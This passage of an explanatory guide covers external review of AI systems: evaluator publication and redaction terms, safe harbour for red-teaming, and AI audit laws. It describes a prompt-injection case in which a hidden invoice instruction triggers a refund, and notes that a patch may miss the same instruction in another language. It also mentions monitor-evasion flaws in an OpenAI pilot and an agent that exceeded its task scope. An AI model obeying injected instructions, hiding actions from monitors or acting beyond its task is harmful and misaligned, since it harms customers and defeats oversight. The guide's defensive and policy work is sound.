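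- Watch the test live, with an automatic stop. Irregular found that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of an agent's legitimate attacks in a cybersecurity test. An alarm for any traffic to an unapproved address would avoid much of that problem.
- Give the agent only temporary passwords that work nowhere outside the test.
- Agree in writing who is responsible for isolation, who can stop the test, and how soon each side must report an incident. AISI contained its incident on 28 July but told OpenAI about it on 3 August.
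- Search the old logs whenever a new kind of incident comes to light, as Anthropic did.

OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its own outside testing that covers many of the same issues, including requests to lower a model's safeguards. Clients will have to allow more time, because a firm that has 48 hours to run thousands of simulations will find it hard to check every connection first.

The simplest precaution would be to cut off internet access entirely, and Semafor's unnamed source said that Irregular had done so for the time being. This makes tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Storing copies of the websites and tools an agent needs inside the test network would preserve some realism without exposing anyone else. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that even following every best practice may no longer be enough.

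The insurer's test is less dangerous, but its assistant can also affect the outside world. Before the reviewer starts, someone should confirm that the copy can't send a real refund, email a real customer or write to the live database. The easiest way is to try each with a harmless example and check that none goes through.

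## Publishing the findings

The people who most need to rely on a review usually had no part in it. The insurer's regulator and the brokers who sell its policies didn't see the reviewer attack the assistant, so they can judge the work only from what the reviewer publishes. A line on the insurer's website saying it "passed an independent review" gives them almost nothing to judge.

### What a report has to contain

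A reader who wants to rely on a report should be able to find the following in it:

- The scope, meaning the system and version the reviewer examined, the claims they tested and the parts they left out.
- The access, including what the reviewer asked for and didn't get. METR disclosed in November 2026 that its interviews at Anthropic had excluded particularly sensitive topics, and that in a few cases Anthropic had held back relevant information, as thezvi reports.
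- The dates of the testing as well as the date of publication. The OpenAI monitoring pilot ended on 11 August and its public summary came out on 22 October, 72 days later, when the system had already changed.
- The methods, in enough detail for another competent tester to repeat or criticise them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, admitted that the AI agents they used for analysis were unreliable, as Mother Jones reported, which helps readers decide how much weight to put on the findings.
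- A conclusion for each claim, with the reviewer's confidence in it.
- The limits, such as questions the reviewer couldn't answer and repairs they didn't check.
- Who chose and paid the reviewer, and what else the company gives them, including free use of its models.
- What the company removed, what right it had to do so, and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material.

Companies rarely object to the first few items, but they argue much more about the last one because evidence of risk is often also confidential.

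It also helps if the reviewer marks each conclusion that rests on private evidence. METR tries to do this throughout its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's February risk report. METR also noted that Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished material, such as a staff survey and internal tests, and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right not to publish it. Without that note, readers might have assumed that METR approved of the decision.

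### Seeing a conclusion and seeing the evidence

If the insurer's reviewer writes only that customers cannot obtain each other's records, a broker has to trust the reviewer's competence and honesty. If the reviewer also reports that the database rejects any request that doesn't match the logged-in customer, and that two specialists spent 80 hours trying and failing to get around this, the broker's security staff can judge whether the conclusion follows, and might notice that nobody tested the password-reset page.

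A rough calculation shows how much a reader loses without the evidence. Take someone who is undecided about a claim and thinks the reviewer gets such questions right four times out of five. After reading the bare conclusion, this person should be 80% confident, even if the evidence was overwhelming, because they have no way of knowing that it was. If a second reviewer of the same quality read the hidden evidence and agreed, the reader's confidence could rise to

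0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

This assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, because both would read the same records, and flawed records could mislead them both. The real gain would therefore be smaller, but still worth having when the company can't show the evidence to everyone.

When a company redacts only material that doesn't matter to the conclusions, a short statement saying so is enough. METR wrote at the top of its report on the February and March pilot with four developers that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, opens with a similar statement about OpenAI.

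A reviewer can often describe what has been left out of a report without revealing it. In a reply to readers about an earlier evaluation for OpenAI, Lucas Sato of METR listed the missing material, which included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still have to trust him on that, but they know what material to request from OpenAI.

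Some people think a company's right to redact disqualifies a review even when the company hardly uses it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that OpenAI's power to remove content, and to limit future access, meant that the work "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". This goes too far, because it treats a report that lost nothing important in the same way as one that lost most of its evidence. But the commenter is right that the power can matter even when the company doesn't use it. A reviewer who expects the company to cut a paragraph may never write it, and that omission won't appear in any redaction statement.

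### Publication terms compared

Reviewers had almost no right to publish when external review of AI systems began. METR did its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement, and it wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (in a story carried by The Indian Express) that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with at least some evaluators. Anthropic disputed that the account was accurate for all of its discussions, and OpenAI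 said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

The resulting terms differ a great deal, even between reviewers at the same company.

| Review | What the reviewer may publish | What the company may remove | What the reviewer may disclose about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Only what Anthropic approves | Anything, by withholding approval | Nothing without approval |
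| Anthropic, second tier | A report, without approval | Material that Anthropic redacts | Can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR's embedded team) | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Can publicly call cuts excessive, without revealing their content |
| METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic | Its overall conclusions about risk, and whatever evidence Anthropic left in | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
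| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them |
| METR and Redwood's July to August pilot at OpenAI | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report | Sensitive information | Nothing independently |

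The pilot's terms were the weakest for the public of any in the table except those in the first row. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own, unlike in some earlier evaluations. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement to Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. OpenAI may have been describing its usual practice, or the practice may have changed since July. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

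Publishing only a short summary was probably reasonable, because 61 pages on how to evade a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. The ban on disclosing redactions is much harder to justify, since a statement like "OpenAI removed one finding from this summary" contains nothing an attacker could use.

SecureBio's terms require readers to take the most on trust. Anthropic says it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides learn to work together, and that it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the current review. Until then, if SecureBio publishes a mild report, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have approved a harsh one. SecureBio could partly fix this by stating in the report that Anthropic had to approve it.

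Apollo's terms are the most precise about unfavourable results. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable. This rule will help in clear cases, but less when a damaging fact is also confidential, because OpenAI can then cite confidentiality and nobody outside can tell whether that was the real reason. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction weakens its report is probably more useful, since it applies whatever OpenAI's motive.

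Apollo has also accepted a restriction on publishing what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week in August. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally attests to it, or if Apollo can confirm it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for getting such statements.

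A good argument for this rule is that engineers misremember things and a reviewer shouldn't publish gossip as fact. But asking OpenAI to attest to a fact may expose the source. OpenAI approves which employees Apollo talks to, so a question about a monitor in August could narrow the source to one or two people. After the dismissals in October, an employee might reasonably decide not to mention the monitor. Apollo can reduce this risk by looking for the fact in records first and asking OpenAI to attest only if that fails.

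ITPro reported that Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The work may do a lot to improve OpenAI's models, but outsiders should treat it as consulting that also produces some publications.

### Anthropic's redactions in November

METR's report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the hardest case so far, because the topic is very important and the public can see little of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further progress. It also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so the public version has only a summary.

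To limit the damage from the redactions, METR added a table of the main evidence it could and could not discuss, according to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR wrote that this table and other remarks in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

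In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision not to share exactly what was driving the speedup. He said the information is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

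The commercial reason for secrecy is ordinary and needs little defence, but it protects Anthropic rather than the public. The roadmap argument is better. If a training method had doubled the pace of progress, publishing it would probably lead several other companies to copy it within months, so keeping it secret would serve the public as well as Anthropic.

The argument is much stronger for descriptions of methods, which a rival could copy, than for effect sizes, which are far less useful to a rival. METR said the redactions had limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, so Anthropic seems to have removed some numbers as well as methods. A number can still help a rival by showing that an approach is worth trying. But Anthropic could perhaps have replaced exact figures with broad ranges, such as "between 20% and 60% of the improvement", which would have let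 readers test METR's reasoning without helping rivals very much.

There is some evidence that Anthropic didn't use redaction to hide bad news. METR could share its overall conclusions, including that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. A company trying to hide unwelcome findings would have redacted those first. Still, outsiders can't rule out that the missing evidence would make the findings more worrying, or that it is weaker than METR believes.

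METR wrote that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". This reliance is a bigger problem when the evidence is ambiguous. Much of the hidden material allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. When informed people disagree about what the records mean, a reader who sees only one team's conclusion misses the other interpretations as well as the details.

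Thezvi wanted fewer redactions but preferred this report to none. He suggested that Congress should want to see the full version, and backed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena seems heavy-handed for a company that invited the review, and it might discourage future invitations. But the idea behind it is sound, because Anthropic's reasons for hiding the evidence from rivals don't apply to a government institute or to a second reviewer bound by the same secrecy as METR. Either could read the 100 pages and report whether they support METR's conclusions.

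Anthropic's new third tier might not have changed the outcome. McCandlish said the November work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so Anthropic's broad right to redact came from an older arrangement. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information from the embedded METR team's work. But according to Clubic, Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and those details would explain a speedup. If the categories include them, Anthropic could still remove much of the same evidence, though the embedded team could at least argue publicly that the cuts went too far.

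### What METR proposed in October

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR proposed that developers agree to private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. METR then said that its own report from Anthropic would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to a later version of the story.

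The demand for openness is modest, since a reviewer could tell readers that something is missing, why, and how much it matters without revealing a trade secret. Apollo's terms and Anthropic's upper two tiers come reasonably close to allowing this, but the summer pilot clearly falls short.

Findings about AI go out of date quickly, so the timing of publication matters. METR published its November review of Anthropic's August risk report 113 days after 15 July, the last day the risk report covered. Anthropic had newer models by then, so the review was partly out of date for readers who wanted to know about current risk. The acceleration report came out a week after METR finished its work at Anthropic, which shows that a company can check 100 pages fairly quickly. A delay is sometimes justified, for instance to let engineers fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but the contract should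 then set a date by which the findings must be published.

As Reuters describes it, the proposal would not guarantee that readers see the evidence. A developer could allow private interviews, publish on time, disclose every redaction and still remove most of what persuaded the reviewer. METR would probably answer that a reviewer can't force a company to reveal real trade secrets, but that honest labelling of redactions is achievable. That seems right for now, though it makes a second reader more valuable.

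A client and a reviewer can settle most of this in one page of their contract. The insurer and its reviewer could agree that the insurer may remove only personal data, passwords and working attack instructions, must give a written reason for each cut within ten working days, and must leave a visible gap. The reviewer could then describe each gap in general terms. If they can't agree on a cut, a lawyer they both named in advance could decide.

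The insurer doesn't have to publish everything. Its engineers need the full report with the steps of every attack, while brokers and customers need a two-page summary. The reviewer should write that summary, because the insurer's marketing department will prefer the favorable findings. The contract should also let the reviewer publicly correct any misquotation of the findings by the insurer.

### Finding flaws without a contract

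Many people who find flaws in AI systems have no agreement with the company. They may be academics, journalists, or customers who entered an unusual prompt. The company can't redact their findings, but it also hasn't promised not to sue them.

The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, would eventually print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on 28 November.

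*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI makes this harder. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a finder who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed, along with the businesses that built on their models. The paper proposes a shared centre that would pass a report to everyone affected. It also calls for a standard report form and for programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, since a company's bug bounty may cover only conventional security and exclude evidence that a model discriminates.

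A standard form for reporting failures is useful because models often fail only some of the time. If the person who finds a failure doesn't record the model version, the exact prompts, the date and the number of attempts, the company's engineers may try once, see a refusal and close the case.

People who find flaws also face a legal problem, because testing a model's safeguards usually breaks the company's terms of service. These commonly forbid users to get around protections or produce harmful material, and a red-teamer has to try both. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the terms and the account suspensions that enforce them deter honest researchers from testing or from publishing what they find. A suspension can seriously harm an academic whose other projects use the same account. The terms do much less to deter criminals,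 who can open another account under a false name.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask companies for two kinds of safe harbour. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts. For example, a company might let a university vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair and open appeal.

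Companies can reasonably object that attackers will claim to be researchers. If someone asks a model for help with a dangerous virus, the developer can't wait weeks to learn whether the request was academic. This is a good reason to suspend the account immediately, but not to refuse a quick appeal. It is a weak reason to suspend someone who is testing for racial bias or wrong advice about flood insurance.

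When Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared company policies in 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offered some form of safe harbour, mostly for traditional security research. OpenAI extended its promise to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety after seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which weakens the promise when the company and the researcher disagree. Companies can change these policies at any time, so anyone planning a test should read the current version, check that it covers a model's behaviour as well as its software, and save a dated copy.

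Two other developments help a little. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover tests for bias. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. HackerOne benefits when more people test its clients' systems, but the standard also helps researchers, who no longer have to interpret a different promise for each company.

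The insurer can offer a safe harbour too, and needs only a web page and someone to read the reports. On the page, it could invite people to test the assistant with their own accounts, ask them to stop as soon as they see another customer's data, promise not to sue those who comply, and allow publication after 90 days. But the insurer's promise doesn't bind the supplier of the underlying model. Attacks on the assistant also reach that model, and the supplier may suspend the insurer's account in response, which would leave every customer without the assistant. The insurer should get the supplier's written agreement before it publishes the invitation.

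## Making the findings count

A review lowers risk only if someone fixes the problems it finds and someone else confirms the fixes. In METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI, the company told both organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that neither had verified the fixes.

The pilot ended 72 days before its public summary came out, so there was probably time to retest at least the worst flaws. OpenAI may well have fixed everything it said it had, but outsiders have only its word that it fixed one flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. Its statement also covers only flaws that affected "production safeguards", so others could still be open.

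### From finding to repair

The company should decide how it will handle findings before it has any. Suppose the insurer's reviewer reports three flaws in the customer assistant. The insurer could record them like this:

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Until then | Retest by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an uploaded invoice triggers a refund | Head of payments | 14 days | Staff approve every refund | The original invoice and 20 new ones |
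| The assistant quotes last year's flood cover | Head of home insurance | 7 days | Staff answer flood questions | 200 questions the engineers haven't seen |
| The log omits failed lookups | Head of security | 30 days | Staff check the database's own log weekly | Ten failed lookups, which should all appear |

Each owner is one person who can spend money and give engineers instructions. The owner needn't be an engineer. The flood error, for example, comes from an old policy document, so the person responsible for those documents should fix it. The deadline should run from the day the insurer hears of the flaw, because weeks can pass between the reviewer's first warning and the final report.

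The reviewer should do the retest because engineers tend to test a patch against the attack they had in mind when they wrote it. A filter that blocks the words "issue a refund" will stop the original invoice but may miss the same instruction in Polish.

The reviewer also has to repeat an unreliable attack often enough to tell whether a patch worked. If an attack worked one time in ten before the patch, ten failures in a row afterwards are weak evidence, because that would happen 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) even if the patch did nothing. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring this chance below 5%. For an attack that worked about half the time, like CAISI's on ChatGPT Agent, five are enough. Even then, the reviewer has shown only that the patch had some effect on that version of the attack. The retest should also include ordinary requests, in case the patch blocks them.

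Some companies act quickly on what outsiders find. OpenAI described "rapid feedback loops" for resolving vulnerabilities in its work with government testers in 2025. That is a good sign, but it is the company's own account, and speed doesn't guarantee that the repairs are good.

The company also needs a rule, written before the results come in, for when a finding blocks release. The insurer's rule might be that it won't launch while any known attack can open another customer's file, or while a severe finding still needs its retest. An executive outside the product team could overrule this, but only in writing, with a reason and a date for reconsidering. Without such a rule, people will argue about severity in the week of the launch, when everyone wants the findings rated "moderate". If the assistant is already live, the rule should list the functions to switch off.

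Findings can stop a release even at a company under heavy commercial pressure. OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent went beyond the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro. But those findings came from OpenAI's own tests, so the case is weak evidence of how the company would treat an outside reviewer's findings. A frontier developer's rule also has to cover models it uses only internally.

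A company can reasonably accept the risk of leaving a flaw unfixed when, for example, the repair would cost $200,000 and the flaw might cost $5,000 a year. It should record who accepted the risk and when that decision expires. Its board should regularly see how many findings are open, overdue, accepted or retested.

The review's conclusion needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring for settings that can change daily. The insurer could add a fixed one-year limit, in case something important changes and nobody notices. It should also assign someone to remove "independently reviewed" from the website when the conclusion expires, or the claim will probably stay there for years.

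### What an audit checks against

A red team can report any flaw it finds, but an auditor needs a standard to judge against. Suppose an auditor discovers that the insurer kept using its assistant for three weeks after the supplier changed the model, without retesting it. If the standard requires retesting within five days, this is a clear failure. Without a standard, one auditor may call it negligent and another normal, and the insurer can dismiss the harsher view as opinion.

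Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors judge a company against its own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. The company's own policies are the easiest standard to use, because they already exist and the company can hardly complain that they are unfair, but a company can pass by promising very little.

Audits that check a developer against its own policy could make company policies worse over time. Suppose one developer promises that two outside teams will test every model for 20 days before release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both use one team for 15 days, the first fails its audit and the second passes. The first company's lawyers will then want to make next year's policy vaguer.

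Audits against a company's own policy still have some value when the policy is specific. METR could say that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold only because Anthropic had published one. Anyone reading such an audit should therefore read the policy first and ask what the company would have to do to break it. It is even better if the client asks the auditor to judge separately whether the company followed its policy and whether the policy is good enough.

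Industry-wide standards would be harder to weaken, but they are immature. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for how they work with AI companies or for what their reports include. Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers their management processes and doesn't mean that a particular assistant keeps customers' files private.

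### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and the first audit is more than a year away. The table shows the situation in December 2026, with the voluntary White House Accord for comparison.

| Measure | Who it covers | Who may review | What becomes public | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | A competent third party, if neither side has a financial interest in the other | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | No automatic penalty, but fines for breaches of the Act or of the developer's own framework |
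| California SB 813 (state process due by 2028) | Developers that volunteer | Organisations that the state designates | Reports by the state agency and the reviewers to the legislature | The official digest lists no penalty for the developer |
| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | People who sell or carry out the AI audits it covers | Registered auditors | Details of each auditor | Removal from the register for auditors who break the rules, but no penalty for the client |
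| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same developers as Illinois, if the model's computing also cost over $100 million | No outside review required | The developer's own safety framework and disclosures | The attorney general can enforce the developer's duties |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where necessary | The European Commission can demand changes and impose fines under the AI Act |
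| White House Accord | Six companies | "An independent external auditor or evaluator" | Left to the companies | No legal penalty |

None of the American measures requires the insurer to have its customer assistant reviewed. Vietnam, by contrast, requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

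#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. From 2028, each large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control, so the law doesn't cover ordinary chatbot errors.

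The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address, including model theft, internal use and the use of outside assessors. But developers set their own thresholds for when a model is dangerous, so the auditor will largely check companies against their own policies. A developer can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", though Brundage and colleagues say the standards for this kind of work are still emerging.

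The Illinois Act limits the audit to one section, which covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models and summaries of risks from internal use, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section. An auditor could still examine how a company handles incidents, because the framework has to cover that, but perhaps not whether the company reported them to the state on time.

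The independence rules let a developer pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer still picks the auditor and can replace it after a harsh report. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares surely counts, but it is less clear whether a joint business group does, like the one Accenture has with Anthropic.

Auditors will get much better access than most reviewers have had, since the developer must give them all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may still restrict note-taking and copying, and may require auditors to read documents on its premises. The auditor must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the information reviewed. If the developer redacts the published report, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, a rule the summer pilot's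 terms would not have met.

The Act is unclear about whether the state can see more of an audit report than the public can. The developer sends officials a redacted copy, and the provision giving them access on request also mentions redactions. But another section exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to hold some. In either case, the developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

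The consequences of a bad audit are modest. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making misleading statements about risk and failing to follow one's own framework, but the Act sets no fine for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. That sum is also about the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues expect for an AAL-2 audit, so a first fine for skipping an audit could cost less than a thorough audit. I doubt a well-known developer would skip the audit, because the embarrassment would hurt it more than the fine.

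Cooley, a law firm, warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Private individuals can't sue under the Act, but a report showing that a company knew about a flaw could help them sue under other laws. Cooley therefore advises developers to consider legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one. That is good advice, though a developer might well keep the results private.

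#### California and New York

California instead regulated the reviewers. Its governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for choosing and overseeing "independent verification organisations". The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have helped developers in court. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The final version drops this presumption. That should reassure critics of competing verifiers, since a lenient certificate won't protect a careless company from lawsuits, but it also gives developers less reason to volunteer for certification.

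AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements and give the client a signed statement that they followed the rules. The public can report misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating a job with the client once the audit ends. A broader rule against relationships that impair independence may cover some of these cases.

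The register will help buyers identify auditors who have broken the rules. It shouldn't reassure buyers much about auditors' skill, because the digest describes the information and fees required of auditors, but no test of whether they can find flaws.

New York's RAISE Act resembles Illinois's law but doesn't require an audit. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California's law on frontier developers doesn't require an audit either, and gives developers 15 days to report incidents.

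#### The EU and Congress

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to using qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, with two main exceptions. They can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

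The second exception is understandable because so few such evaluators exist. But it also gives companies an easy excuse, especially those that offer evaluators five days and poor access. The Commission could prevent much of this by asking what terms the company offered when it looked for evaluators.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these developers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, a hundred times the highest fine for a single violation in Illinois. These are the strongest powers in the table, because the Commission chooses the experts and the company can't decline their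 review.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in the US Congress, but a federal law could eventually replace the state rules. Illinois has partly prepared for this by letting developers comply through a federal law instead, provided that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. Congress could also simply override the states. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers, so the Illinois audit requirement could disappear before anyone has published a report under it.

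### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, but these steps are voluntary.

Because of the word "or", a signatory could plausibly claim to have kept the promise either with an audit of the whole company or with four days of testing one model, though these are very different jobs.

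When OpenAI announced its four embedded assessments in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge of employee-like access. The accord may have given OpenAI an easier promise to measure itself against. Anthropic gave METR its embedded role in October, though it had already committed to embedded reviewers before signing the accord.

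The two companies with the most visible follow-up had both promised outside review before the accord existed, so it is hard to credit the accord with much of what they did. A better test will be whether the other four signatories let outsiders examine their safety practices and publish what they find.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried compulsory audits of AI, with poor results. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers can use automated tools to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

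The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines on hiring have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so that law lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

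The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably didn't use such tools. Others could decide for themselves that the law didn't apply, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if its score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with the CV can avoid the audit, and outsiders can't see how the recruiters really decide. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either that the employer was exempt or that it had broken the law.

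Employers also had a financial reason to interpret the law this way. Fines start at up to $500 per violation and rise to at most $1,500. They can accumulate daily, but only if the city notices. A published ratio of 0.6 could attract a discrimination lawsuit, so employers with the worst results had the most to gain from publishing nothing.

The city was unlikely to notice violations. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the responsible city department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. When the auditors made test calls to the city's information line about these tools, operators sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

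Complaints are a bad way to enforce this kind of law, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software played any part in the decision.

Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its law sets numerical thresholds, although developers do the counting themselves, and the state will publish a list of registered large frontier developers. If a company on that list has published no audit report by 2029, anyone can notice and ask why. But like New York City's law, the Illinois law doesn't require companies to act on what an audit finds.

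### Insurance, buyers, investors and lawsuits

Insurers could make a review a condition of cover. Miles Brundage expects them to, and according to The Decoder he suggested that firms insuring businesses against interruptions might require independent evaluations from clients that rely heavily on AI. This is only a forecast, and an AI insurer helps fund his institute. Insurance has spread inspection before, as in the United States, where the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. So far there is little sign that insurers have done the same for AI.

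An insurer that wants its clients reviewed would have to offer a large discount for having a review, or refuse cover without one. If a company pays $200,000 a year for cover, a 10% discount saves it $20,000, which won't pay for a $60,000 review. Insurers won't offer such discounts or require reviews if their policies exclude AI losses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' pending requests for these exclusions quickly, whichever way they decide.

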